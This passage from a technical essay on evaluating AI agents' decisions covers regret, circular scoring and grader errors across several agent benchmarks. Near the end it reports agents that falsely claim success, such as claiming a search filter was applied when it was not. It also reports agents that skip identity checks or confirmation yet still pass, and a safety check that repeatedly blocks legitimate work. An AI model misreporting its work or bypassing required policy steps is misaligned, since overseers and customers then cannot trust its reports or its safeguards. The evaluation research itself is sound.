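The safest choice is A, which scores at most 5 points below the best choice. That 5-point gap is the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret of any choice. If the only possible deadlines are 10 and 14 days, B is the best choice for both, so the minimax regret is 0 and looking up the deadline can't improve this order.

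Tang and colleagues calculated this value for every missing fact and paired facts that could change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that couldn't, such as the return times of two different vehicles. The four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better targeted than random ones. In a supplier test, the same calculation would identify the orders where retrieval makes a difference.

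Computing regret requires a score for every option, including those the agent rejected. Historical data rarely contain such scores, because nobody knows how a rejected supplier, for example, would have performed. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) obtained them by simulating a market crash. An agent chose between forcing indebted investors to sell early and placing a standing offer to buy. The simulator then ran both measures with the same random inputs and compared the results.

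On 24 new simulated markets, the one agent with a complete record had a mean regret of 8.878 when it could only observe the market and 3.785 when it could first experiment on a laboratory version of each market. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 1.0 to 9.5, so the experiments probably helped, but the size of the benefit is unclear. Because the laboratory and the real test used different random events, even an ideal agent would sometimes have chosen the measure that turned out worse.

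### Finding faults in the selector

With a simulated judge, the researcher can compute every option's rating in advance. If A, B and C are rated 55, 60 and 0 and the agent orders from A, the selector must not have chosen the highest-rated option. With a live evaluator, the researcher would first have to check whether it had rated A highest on that call.

Measuring *a* is useful only if the selector does more than take the top score. If it just returns the highest-rated option, and the same scoring rule defines the reference choice, *a* equals 1 by design. A selector worth testing might be a language model that reads the ratings and writes the order, or an agent that decides which suppliers to have rated and when to stop looking.

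| Fault | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored ratings | B has 60 points and A has 55, but the agent orders from A | Compare the order with the highest rating in the log |
| Broken tie handling | A and B tie at 55, and the agent takes the first on the list instead of the cheaper one | List the suppliers in a different order and run the case again |
| Stopping early | The agent has A rated first, finds it acceptable and orders without having B rated | Move the best supplier down the list and see whether accuracy falls |
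| Too few options considered | The agent shortlists A and C, so B never gets a rating | Compare the shortlist with the full list of suppliers |

The first, third and fourth examples all end with an order from A and a regret of 5 points. Splitting the regret in two helps to locate the fault:

regret = (best available score − best rated score) + (best rated score − chosen score)

An agent that ignores the ratings loses 0 + 5, with the whole loss coming from selection, because it had B rated and rejected it. An agent that stops early or leaves B off its shortlist loses 5 + 0, because it never had B rated. The log shows whether B was on that agent's shortlist. Better instructions for reading the ratings might help the agent that ignored them but would not help the others.

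Regret can't detect broken tie handling, because choosing any of the tied options gives zero regret. Broken tie handling can still matter to the company, because an agent that always picks the first-listed of the tied suppliers gives that supplier an unearned advantage. The test therefore needs some deliberate ties and a check against the stated tie-break rule. It also needs long lists, because a list of three won't reveal that an agent rates only the first five suppliers.

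### Right verdicts without the evidence

An agent can also make the right choice without finding the evidence for it. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a benchmark of 750 tasks in which the visible information often points to the wrong verdict. In one task, a customer who has returned 15 of 30 orders asks for a refund. This looks like fraud, but the customer's history shows that every return was a size exchange, so the agent should approve the refund. Other tasks involve moderating Reddit posts and reviewing Wikipedia edits.

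The researchers ran eight models on 115 of the tasks and scored three parts of each run separately:

- **Investigation** is the share of the required pages that the agent visited. A program determines this by matching web addresses.
- **Reasoning** is a score from 0 to 1 for the agent's explanation. A language-model judge assigns it after comparing the explanation with the key facts and the correct verdict.
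- **Decision** comes from a fixed table, which gives 1 for the correct verdict, 0.8 for an acceptable alternative and 0 for anything else. If the correct verdict is to deny a refund, for example, passing the case to a person scores 0.8.

In a second condition, the agents received hints about where to look.

| Tasks | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision | Change in investigation with hints | Change in decision with hints |
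|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 29.7% | 37.1% | 53.9% | +3.2 points | 0 |
| Shopping | 37.7% | 31.2% | 41.2% | +16.0 points | +11.4 points |
| Reddit | 48.7% | 26.2% | 64.9% | +9.0 points | +7.9 points |

Sakib and colleagues report that the decision score exceeded the reasoning score in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task type, though their results table shows 21. The gap was widest on Reddit tasks where the answer depended on a user's posting history, with an average reasoning score of 5.0% and an average decision score of 70.8%. The researchers conclude that the agents relied on surface cues instead of evidence, which corresponds to a high *b* in the formula.

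Part of the gap, however, comes from the scoring. The reasoning score follows a strict rubric, while the decision score gives generous credit for caution. Qwen-3 235B scored 61.7% for its Wikipedia decisions, but 27.4 points of that came from acceptable alternatives, leaving about 34 points for exactly correct verdicts. Counting only exact verdicts also changed how the models ranked. The correlation between the original and exact-only rankings was 0.94 for Reddit, but 0.58 for shopping and 0.33 for Wikipedia. An agent that passed every difficult case to a person could do fairly well without opening any pages, so the scores need a baseline, such as an agent that always escalates.

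One group of Reddit tasks seems to show a low *a* instead. When agents had to check a post against its original source, they visited 75.0% of the required pages, the highest share of any Reddit group, but their decision score was the lowest, at 40.4%. The agents apparently reached the evidence and then chose badly, although visiting a page doesn't prove that an agent took in the important fact.

The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret. Hints increased investigation but left the average decision score unchanged. The researchers suggest that agents fail when the evidence contradicts a convincing first impression, but a simpler explanation may be that the increase was too small to change the score much. Under the formula, raising the hit rate by 3.2 points can raise accuracy by at most 3.2 points, even if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Investigation measures the share of pages visited, which isn't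 quite a hit rate, but a similar limit should apply.

The agents also investigated very little on Wikipedia in either condition. Each task required three or four pages, and the software opened one of them automatically, which accounts for nearly all of the 29.7%. Five of the eight models made worse decisions with hints. Qwen-3 32B's score fell by 13.0 points, but with only 35 Wikipedia tasks, that is a difference of four or five tasks.

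### Grading treatment decisions in code

Sakib and colleagues still needed a language model to grade the reasoning. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) graded cancer-treatment decisions entirely in code. Their benchmark has 1,586 decisions based on US treatment guidelines and 419 based on published cases of colorectal cancer. Nine models answered each question in a structured form, with separate fields for the decision, the next step, any missing information and the reasoning. The models had no search tools, so a wrong answer could come from a gap in medical knowledge but not from a failed search.

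The scorer works in three phases:

1. **Reading the answer.** The program checks that the required fields are present and repairs common slips, such as a field named "need" instead of "needs". If it still can't read the answer, it records a technical failure.
2. **Checking the direction.** The program determines whether the model chose to act or to stop and ask for information, and compares this with the reference answer.
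3. **Checking the content.** If the right decision is to stop, the program compares the information the model requested with a reference list. It uses a dictionary of synonyms and gives less weight to common words such as "status". If the right decision is to act, it compares the wording of the next step with the reference, using a threshold of 0.35 for the overlap in words. It also looks for recommendations that use similar words but contradict the reference.

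The program combines the results of the second and third phases into a verdict of correct, partial or incorrect. Checking the direction alone would be too easy a test. About 84% of the guideline questions call for more information, so a model that always requested more would usually get the direction right, even if it couldn't identify which information was needed.

For the colorectal cases, the program compares lists of drugs using F1, which weights precision and recall equally. A correct answer needs an F1 of at least 0.67, the right treatment aim and no drug that the reference rules out. The exact threshold matters for short lists: if the reference has three drugs, leaving one out gives an F1 of 0.80, which passes, while replacing one with a different drug gives 0.667, which just misses.

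The researchers exclude unreadable answers from accuracy and report them separately as a measure of each model's robustness. This makes sense for a study of medical judgement, since a missing bracket isn't a medical mistake. It makes less sense for an agent that has to place orders, because an order the program can't read doesn't get placed. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 orders right and 10 wrong, and the other 10 are unreadable. Its accuracy is 89% if the unreadable orders are excluded and 80% if they count as wrong.

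In the oncology study, less than 1% of responses were cut off and unreadable for eight of the nine models, so excluding them would have had little effect on those models' scores. The effect could be larger in a retrieval test if long records make unreadable answers more common in some conditions than in others. Excluding those answers would then mean that *a* and *b* were calculated from different sets of cases. Reporting accuracy with and without the unreadable answers would show whether this affects the results.

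Two oncologists agreed with the scorer's verdict in 93.1% of 245 reviews. They could see the verdict before giving their own opinion, which may have raised the agreement.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score on the guideline questions, with 37.2% correct. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 scored 30.2% and 32.2%, too close to separate statistically, but their mistakes differed. GPT-5.5 acted when it should have asked for information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible, on 20.6% of the questions. For GLM-5 and the six other cautious models, the figure was between 4.2% and 7.7%. The scorer can count these mistakes because it labels each failure by type. The labels serve part of the purpose of regret without requiring anyone to put a number on the harm.

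The scorer also found a medical counterpart to ignored ratings. On 3.1% to 9.1% of the questions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the right next step but the final answer wasn't correct. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure to act on knowledge. Some of these cases are ambiguous. The models often listed two or three acceptable treatments and then asked for more information, and listing the right treatment doesn't show that the model preferred it. A supplier test with a simulated judge avoids this ambiguity, because the log contains a rating for each supplier the agent considered.

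## When the score follows from the design of the test

To calculate selection accuracy, someone has to decide which supplier is the right choice. The quickest method is to run the scoring rule on the correct records and take the supplier with the highest score. With the 10-day deadline, the rule gives A 55 points, B 60 and C 0, so B becomes the reference choice. An agent that retrieves the right policy applies the same rule to the same numbers, so it must rank the suppliers in the same order and choose B.

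This is circular scoring, in which the rule that produces the agent's choice also defines the correct answer. (*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) uses "circularity" in a wider sense, for benchmarks that gradually change what people mean by the ability they test.)

### How accuracy turns into a copy of the hit rate

Selection accuracy is *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*, where *h* is the hit rate and *a* and *b* are the agent's accuracy with and without the right parameters. If the selector takes the top-rated option and the same rule sets the reference, *a* is 1, which leaves

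selection accuracy = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

With *h* at 0.80 and *b* at 0.25, accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85. A better retriever that raises *h* to 0.90 raises accuracy to 0.925. This increase follows arithmetically from the higher hit rate, so it is not evidence that better retrieval leads to better decisions. Each extra point of hit rate adds 1 − *b*, or 0.75 points of accuracy, and anyone who knows *b* can calculate the hit rate from the accuracy. *b* does not reflect the agent's judgement either, because it depends on the wrong records, the offers and the program's fallback values.

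The formula doesn't include the quality of the scoring rule. If an offer loses 5 points per percentage point of defects, B is both the agent's choice and the reference, and if it loses 15 points, A is both. A rule that ranked the most expensive supplier first would also give an *a* of 1. A tester can check for this problem by using an absurd rule for both the agent and the reference and running the test again. If accuracy hardly changes, the test wasn't measuring whether the agent buys well.

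*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example from information retrieval, in which a test counts the top ten documents from BM25 as the correct ones. BM25 would then get a perfect score for its own top ten.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, measured how much a less obvious version of this inflates scores. They re-ranked the results of every system entered in a 2024 TREC evaluation using grades from UMBRELA, a language-model tool already in use for grading passages for relevance, then scored the new rankings with the same grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. With human grades, those twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

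The re-ranking also increased the share of system pairs that UMBRELA and the human assessors ordered differently, from roughly 8% to 18% among the top 60 systems. The assessors had graded only 27 queries, so the exact order of systems with similar scores is uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a score gap of more than 0.2.

Re-ranking with UMBRELA also improved the results according to the human grades, so UMBRELA was a good component. But it was no longer a good way to measure systems once they contained it. The same could be true of a supplier rule. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many studies warn of this problem but few have measured it. With a simulated judge, the overlap can be complete, because the rule has no random variation and uses the same numbers in the system and in the evaluation.

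### Milder forms

Even when a test has an independent reference, its design can determine much of the score, for example when the records are written to fit the rule. The invented purchasing policy states a deadline in days because the rule needs a deadline in days as input. A real policy might exempt spare parts, or require delivery "before the next scheduled maintenance". A test without such clauses provides little evidence of how often the agent would get usable parameters from a real store.

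Another way is to compare the agent with a baseline that lacks the deciding field. Suppose that, without the policy, the baseline is right 25% of the time, the same as the agent when its search fails. Under circular scoring, the agent's lead is *h* × (1 − *b*), or 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percentage points. The designer can widen that lead by choosing more orders in which the deadline matters. A fairer baseline would have the same information in a cruder form, such as the whole policy store pasted into the prompt.

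Tuning the weights on the test cases can inflate measured accuracy even when a person supplies the right answers. Suppose a buyer has marked the best supplier for 20 orders, each with two acceptable offers, and a researcher tries 50 scoring rules that are no better than tossing a coin. If the rules' errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one rule matches the buyer on 15 or more orders. Neighbouring weights usually give similar choices, so the real chance would be lower, but the researcher should still report accuracy on orders not used for tuning. Mahesh and colleagues had a version of this problem when they selected their founder rules using founders who later served as test cases.

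### What a circular test is good for

Circular scoring is a sound way to test software. If the researcher supplies the correct policy for 100 orders, accuracy should be 100%. A result of 97% means that the code mishandles three orders, perhaps in the parser, the unit conversion or the tie-break.

The score can also be used to compare retrievers. If one retriever scores 85% and another 92.5% on the same orders, the second one's records more often lead to the choice that the correct records would have produced. The score is more useful than a hit rate in one respect, because it ignores harmless errors such as the expired 14-day deadline. But a score of 92.5% shows only that, with this scoring rule and these orders, the retrieved records led to the same supplier as the correct records in 92.5% of cases. It doesn't show that the agent chooses the right supplier that often.

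A flawed reference can misrank systems when one of them works in the same way as the reference. BM25 labels, for example, ranked some search systems nearly backwards in Agichtein and colleagues' study. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), whose reference answers come from a language model, argues that errors in those answers do no harm if the aim is only to rank models, because they affect every tested model equally. That condition may hold when comparing two retrievers that feed the same supplier rule, but it does not hold when comparing a selector that uses the rule with a language model that has never seen it.

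Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, argue that a score is evidence about a model only if the model itself makes all the decisions the benchmark claims to test. They found that an existing benchmark of their own, in which agents download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the rest, did not meet this condition. Two frontier models scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8, because the surrounding software handled retries, pagination and duplicates for all of them. The grader also checked the form of a submission instead of its content, and gave invented records the same 0.987 out of 1 as correct ones.

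Changing only the software or only the grader didn't fix the benchmark. When the researchers changed both, leaving the decisions to the models and comparing submissions with the true records, the scores of eight models spread out from 0 to 0.974. For benchmarks where the software has to keep making the decisions, they recommend describing the score as a property of the whole system. In the supplier test, the simulated judge does the rating, so the score can show that the agent's language model searches well, if the model writes the queries, but not that it has good purchasing judgement.

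### A reference rule that a small model could learn

In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) compared systems that decide how to support university students. Each system received the records of 800 Open University students at four points in a course and chose among five actions: arranging a call with a tutor, sending study material, sending a reminder, reducing the student's load, or doing nothing. A six-step rule determined the correct action. For example, it prescribed a call with a tutor when a student's score was below 40.

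Two small models were trained on the rule's answers for other students, apart from a 6% overlap in one comparison. Both matched the rule for 99.8% of students on day 14 and for 88.0% to 98.5% at the later dates. Atkinson, who founded the company developing the system, writes that circular evaluation is "architecturally impossible" because the trained model can't read or alter the rule's answers while it runs.

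That excludes one kind of leak, but the models still receive five of the six facts about a student that the rule uses. They don't receive the sixth, the student's final result. As printed, the rule depends on that result only for students who score at least 60, submit work no more than three days late, and meet one of two further conditions. Either they score below 65 and have fewer than 200 clicks on the course website, or they have made more than one previous attempt and are studying over 400 credits. For everyone else, the five facts that the models receive determine the answer.

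Atkinson reaches much the same conclusion in the section on limitations, attributing the high scores to the close fit between the input features and the rule, and warning against reading them as robust generalisation. The scores show only that a small model can copy a short rule, which Atkinson calls "trivially learnable from 2,240 examples with any classifier".

Atkinson considers a different finding more robust, that language models without such training recommend too much help. On day 56 the rule called for action for 29.9% of students, while GPT-4o recommended it for 73.5%. But GPT-4o had not been given the rule's thresholds. In a later trial, when its prompt included criteria for each action and some examples, it agreed with the reference in 87.6% to 93.5% of cases and recommended slightly too little help. Much of the original gap may therefore come from asking GPT-4o to follow a policy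 it had not been given.

The reference also seems to have changed between analyses. The main results table lists GPT-4o's accuracy on day 56 as 89.8%. But if GPT-4o's intervention rate was 43.6 percentage points higher than the rule's, it must have been wrong about at least 43.6% of students, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 56.4%. Another passage gives 51.9%, which is within that limit. For day 14, the rule requires action for 10.3% of students in one table and tutor calls for 93.0% in another. Missing values are a possible cause, because few students have marks two weeks into a course, and a program that reads an empty score as 0 would send nearly all students to a tutor.

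Atkinson also had a language-model judge rate the systems, and concludes that it does not detect excessive intervention. The clearest evidence comes from two systems that used the same trained model to make decisions and differed only in which language model wrote the explanation. They scored 0.849 and 0.918, so the prose evidently affected the scores. GPT-4o scored 0.899, higher than one of the two, although it intervened far too often by the rule's standard.

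Atkinson puts more weight on another pair of systems. The judge scored a database-search system higher than a document-search system (0.818 against 0.743), although the database-search system was less accurate under the rule (56.3% against 65.4%). This pair is weaker evidence of the same fault, because the database-search system over-intervened by less on average (13.6 points against 18.4).

### A rule engine that checks the model's own choices

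A test can use its own rules as the reference without being circular. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models $100,000 in a simulated market and 30 trading decisions per session. A rule engine accepted or rejected each order. In a setting modelled on mainland China's stock market, for example, the engine rejected orders priced more than 10% away from the previous close and sales of shares bought the same day. The language model chooses the order and the engine only checks it, so an order can fail the check. On average, the engine rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's.

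Luo and colleagues say that experts don't need to approve these reference outcomes, as long as the code is correct and the test clearly states which relevant facts the model can see. That is reasonable for a claim about obeying the simulator's rules, and the researchers don't claim to certify compliance in real markets. But their original prompt left out some facts that the engine used, including how many shares the model had bought that day. In one trade, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to sell 900 shares when only 800 were eligible, which it couldn't have worked out from the prompt. The order also broke the 10% price limit, which the model had mentioned in its reasoning.

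The rejection rate rewards not trading. A session with no orders counts as 0% rejected, so a program that never traded would beat every model in the study. Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions. For this reason, Luo and colleagues report how often each model traded.

In a second task, models had to say whether a marked trade was part of market manipulation. The program that generated the trades also supplied the labels. The scores below are F1 values. "Marking the close" means concentrating large trades near the end of a trading period.

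| Detector | F1, all five kinds of manipulation | F1, marking the close |
|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 60.6–70.9 | 52.5–70.5 |
| Fixed rules | 70.0 | 53.1 |
| Classifier trained on the generator's labels | 89.2 | 100.0 |

Whether a trade counts as marking the close depends on when the period ends, and none of the detectors had that information. The classifier still made no mistakes, probably because it had learned a pattern in how the generator writes these trades, such as their size. Real manipulators would have no reason to follow the same pattern. The classifier's lead over the language models, which received no labelled examples, is therefore weak evidence about which would catch more manipulation in a real market.

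The generator had also given some traders names that revealed their roles. Replacing those names with neutral ones lowered the language models' F1 by 8.0 to 18.1 points. The table shows the main results, which use the neutral names.

### Rules that play the participants

*Bias Cascade* uses a reference from outside the simulation. Its tasks are based on published experiments with people, such as tests of whether the chance to punish freeloaders makes a group contribute more. Rule-following participants scored 0.853, and the best language-model simulation scored 0.453.

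The language model GLM-5.3 wrote those rules in a single pass, with full information about how each simulated environment runs, and they were not tuned afterward. The rules produced the published direction in all 30 tasks when results were averaged over five sets of simulated participants.

This result confirms that the tasks are possible, but it doesn't show that the rules match human behavior. A rule's author who knows the environment can look for actions that lead to the expected result, and GLM-5.3 had probably already learned many of the results. It scored 0.847 when asked directly which way each effect would go, almost the same as its rules. A closer comparison would have GLM-5.3 write the rules without seeing how the environments work.

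As the study states each comparison, the expected effect is positive in 27 of the 30 tasks. Someone who answered "positive" to every direct question would be right 27 times and wrong three times, for a score of (27 − 3)/30 = 0.80. Of the eight models, only GLM-5.3 scored higher. This strategy wouldn't work in the simulations, where participants who always act the same way produce no effect, so the low scores there are harder to dismiss.

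### Breaking the circle

The most convincing reference for scoring a decision is what happened afterwards. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) identifies unnecessary help by checking whether the student's unassisted answer was correct. On code-debugging problems that the student got right alone, GPT-5.2 intervened every time and Gemini 3 Flash 74% of the time. When the models could see the student's full reasoning and whether the answer was correct, both rates fell to 6%. This supports Atkinson's suspicion that models offer too much help, without relying on anyone's threshold for a tutor call. For a choice of supplier, the equivalent reference is whether the parts arrived on time and worked, but a company learns this only about the supplier it used.

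Independent experts can provide a reference for the other suppliers too. They should see the offers and the full policy but not the scoring rule or its ratings, and they should make their choices before the agent runs. Even a small set can expose a large error, as Clarke and Dietz's 27 queries did.

The designer can let the reference depend on a fact the judge isn't given. Suppose B quotes 9 days but delivers 30% of its orders late, while A is always punctual. A late delivery scores 0, so B's expected score is 0.7 × 60 = 42, and A, which scores 55, becomes the reference choice. The judge still picks B, for a regret of 13 points. If such hidden facts change the reference in 20% of orders, *a* falls from 1 to 0.80. With *h* still at 0.80 and *b* at 0.25, accuracy falls from 85% to 69%. The final result in Atkinson's rule was also hidden, but it could change the answer for only a narrow group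 of students, so the designer should count how often a hidden fact changes the answer.

Having another person write a second rule takes less work than any of these. That person should receive the company's aims in plain words, such as "parts that arrive in time and rarely fail, at a fair price", and shouldn't see the first rule. If the second rule takes off 15 points per percentage point of defects, A scores 45 and B 40, so an agent that follows the first rule gets this order wrong under the second. Reporting accuracy under both rules shows how far the result depends on one person's weights. It won't reveal anything that both authors left out, such as whether the supplier answers the phone.

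## Where fixed rules grade agents wrongly

Even when an independent buyer has confirmed that B is the right supplier, a grading program can fail to recognise an order placed with B. If the agent writes "Supplier B Ltd" and the program accepts only the exact text "B", it marks a correct order as a failure, which is a false fail. In a false pass, the program accepts a run that a careful person would reject.

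Comparisons with human reviewers show five ways in which fixed rules produce these errors.

| Error | Example from the supplier test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a valid alternative | A and B tie at 55 points, but the answer key lists only B | False fail |
| Counting a format error as a wrong decision | The order goes to "Supplier B Ltd" and the key has "B" | False fail |
| Using a wrong reference | The key relies on an expired 7-day deadline and lists A | Either |
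| Accepting an unsafe or lucky success | The agent never looks up the deadline and guesses B | False pass |
| Leaving out a condition | The policy requires a manager's approval, and the program never checks for it | False pass |

The last two often occur together, because an unsafe run usually passes when the rule lacks the check that would have caught it. Nearly all the evidence concerns judges outside the agent, but a simulated judge inside it could make the same errors.

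### Correct work that a rule rejects

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as shopping or updating records in workplace software. The agents used four language models, and their tasks came from five benchmarks. Six experts judged whether each run had achieved its goal. When two people labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The researchers compared the experts' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own rules and 12 language-model judges.

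The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. For every 100 runs that the experts considered successful, the rules passed 56 of them and 11 that the experts considered failures, for a total of 67.

In one task, a user asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule marked this answer wrong because it accepted only the words "Acadia National Park" on their own. A looser rule that accepted any answer containing those words would also pass "It is not Acadia National Park". The programs in Agichtein and colleagues' study similarly missed a passage about cold bridging that used different words.

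The undercount also differed between agents, as the results for WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, show.

| Agent's model | Success according to experts | According to rules | According to GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The percentages for the first three agents correspond to 78 tasks each. Experts judged that Claude completed 43 tasks and Qwen 26. Under the rules, they passed 24 and 23, which almost erased Claude's lead. Exact matching would penalize full-sentence answers more than answers of a word or two, but the study doesn't test whether this explains Claude's larger drop.

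The rules also put Qwen three tasks ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o seven tasks ahead. The GPT-4o judge ranked Qwen higher too, so replacing the rules with that judge would not have corrected the ranking.

Graders that compare stored data can be too strict in the same way. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks of how well agents use software tools, such as a function that changes an order.

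| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Runs reviewed | Verdicts the experts disagreed with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, retail | Rules that check the final database, plus checks on the agent's replies | 112 | 11 | 90.2% |
| BFCL v4 | Rules that check the tool calls and the state of a simulated system | 200 | 40 | 80.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | A language model that checks the answer against reference claims | 89 | 12 | 86.5% |
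| LiveMCPBench | A language model that judges the run | 95 | 29 | 69.5% |

The experts disagreed with 18.5% of the official verdicts overall. The model-graded benchmarks had error rates of 13.5% and 30.5%, against 9.8% and 20.0% for the other two, so neither method was consistently better. The figures don't give a precise ranking of the graders, because the tasks differed between benchmarks and the agent tested on tau2-bench used a different model from the rest. The annotators spent 89 hours on the review, or about 11 minutes per run. The study doesn't report hiding the official verdicts from them.

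In one group of 50 BFCL tasks, the grader failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final data didn't match the reference. Some of those agents had left out a required action. Others had done the job, but the data differed in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. Some runs ended before the agent could correct an earlier mistake. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 failures were unfair.

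A grader for supplier orders that compared whole records would wrongly fail a correct order if the agent added "please use the rear entrance". Comparing only the supplier, part and quantity would avoid this, but the grader would then miss a change to the payment terms.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also built their own benchmark, in which rules check the facts that a task requires and a language model grades only qualities such as clear communication. The model's grade can't override a failed check. The benchmark agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%, and all 19 errors were runs that it wrongly failed.

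Those errors still affected some models more than others. The benchmark and the experts each passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 of 70 tasks, but the benchmark passed GPT-4o mini on 58 and the experts passed it on 64. This widened the gap between the two models from two tasks to eight.

Format errors can do more damage inside an agent. Suppose B's record gives its delivery time as "9 d." but the agent's parser recognises only "days". If the agent drops offers it can't read, the company orders from A. A grader that uses the same parser would also list A as the right choice, so the test would record a success.

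Im found a related fault in a safety check that ran before each change to a database. A language model made the decision, but fixed code prepared its evidence and kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status appeared at character 950. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status, and the software then blocked the change.

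### When the answer key is wrong

A rule can work exactly as written and still fail good work because its reference is wrong. In one case from the tool-use audit, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The grader required the reply to contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling. The agent failed, although its five actions and the final database were all correct. (The audit lists this case under retail tasks even though it concerns flights, so its records may contain a mix-up.)

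In a less clear case, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a person without making the returns. The benchmark passed the run because the database was unchanged, as the answer key required. Vaghasiya and colleagues call this a false pass. But the key suggests that whoever wrote the task thought the agent shouldn't make the returns. If so, either the key was wrong or the transfer was acceptable, and we can't tell which from the final database.

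Answer keys can also go out of date. Suppose the company changes its deadline from 10 days to 7 and nobody updates the key, which still lists B. An agent that finds the new policy and orders from A fails, while one that uses an old copy passes. A better retriever would then lower the score. When several strong agents give the same answer to a case and it differs from the key, the researcher should check the key before blaming the agents.

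### Successes that should have failed

Many benchmarks grade only the final result, so an agent can break rules along the way and still pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls these passes "corrupt successes". It found violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and disqualifying those runs changed how the models ranked. The paper also found accidental successes caused by faults in the benchmark, such as the behaviour of its simulated users.

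The retail part of tau2-bench has similar gaps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the benchmark's scoring doesn't check whether the agent verified the customer's identity before acting or got valid confirmation for a change. In three of 1,368 retail runs, the agent updated an address after modifying an order's items, although the policy required updating the address first. In two others, the agent changed an address without first getting the customer's confirmation. All five runs earned full marks because the final database was correct.

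Those breaches were rare and may have done no harm, but an agent that skips an identity check will treat an impostor the same way as a real customer. Checking the final database can't detect this problem if every simulated customer is genuine.

To find out which failures different graders miss, Im compared them with human labels on 120 of the study's 2,160 tau2-bench runs. The sample covered different patterns of disagreement between graders, and Im weighted the results to represent the full set. Two annotators worked independently and answered three questions about each run:

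- Did the agent handle the customer's request correctly?
- Did it comply with the policy?
- Was it right to change the data, or to leave it alone?

The annotators saw the policy, the conversation, and the database changes, but not the answer key, the name of the agent's model, or any grader's verdict. They agreed on 84.2% of the runs for the first question and 75.0% for the third. For policy compliance they agreed on only 65.0%, which rose to 74.2% after they clarified the criterion and judged again. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. The annotators were Im and a colleague, so the labels are less independent than those of outside reviewers would be.

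The "simple rule" in the table below is Im's check for missing or unexpected database changes. The 53 wrong decisions include the 11 forbidden changes.

| Grader | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changing data caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 5 | 34 | 11 |
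| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |

The simple rule missed 29 wrong decisions. In 25 of them, the task required a change and the agent made one, but it made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. If a customer asked to exchange a blue shirt for a red one and the agent sent a green one, the rule would pass the run.

The benchmark's own scoring compares the details of the final data, so it caught more of these errors but also failed more correct runs. Im estimates that, judged by whether the agent handled the request correctly, the benchmark's scoring wrongly passed 7.0% of all runs and wrongly failed 11.2%, compared with 21.6% and 1.9% for the simple rule. Adding detail to a rule can therefore reduce wrong passes but increase wrong failures.

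None of the four graders in the main comparison did better on policy compliance than a rule that always answered "compliant", which would match the human labels in an estimated 68.8% of runs. The annotators also disagreed with each other, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the policy. "Deliver within 10 days" is easy to write as a rule, but "avoid suppliers with a poor record" requires someone to decide first what counts as poor.

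### Model judges make mistakes too

A language model can recognise that "Supplier B Ltd" is B when a fixed rule does not, but model judges often make the opposite error and count failures as successes. In *AgentRewardBench*, the most precise judge, a version of GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. For every 100 real successes, it reported about 119 successes, of which about 36 were actually failures.

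In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased. A program that checked for a completed purchase would have caught this error. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge accepted the claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also finds that model judges systematically miss false claims of success.

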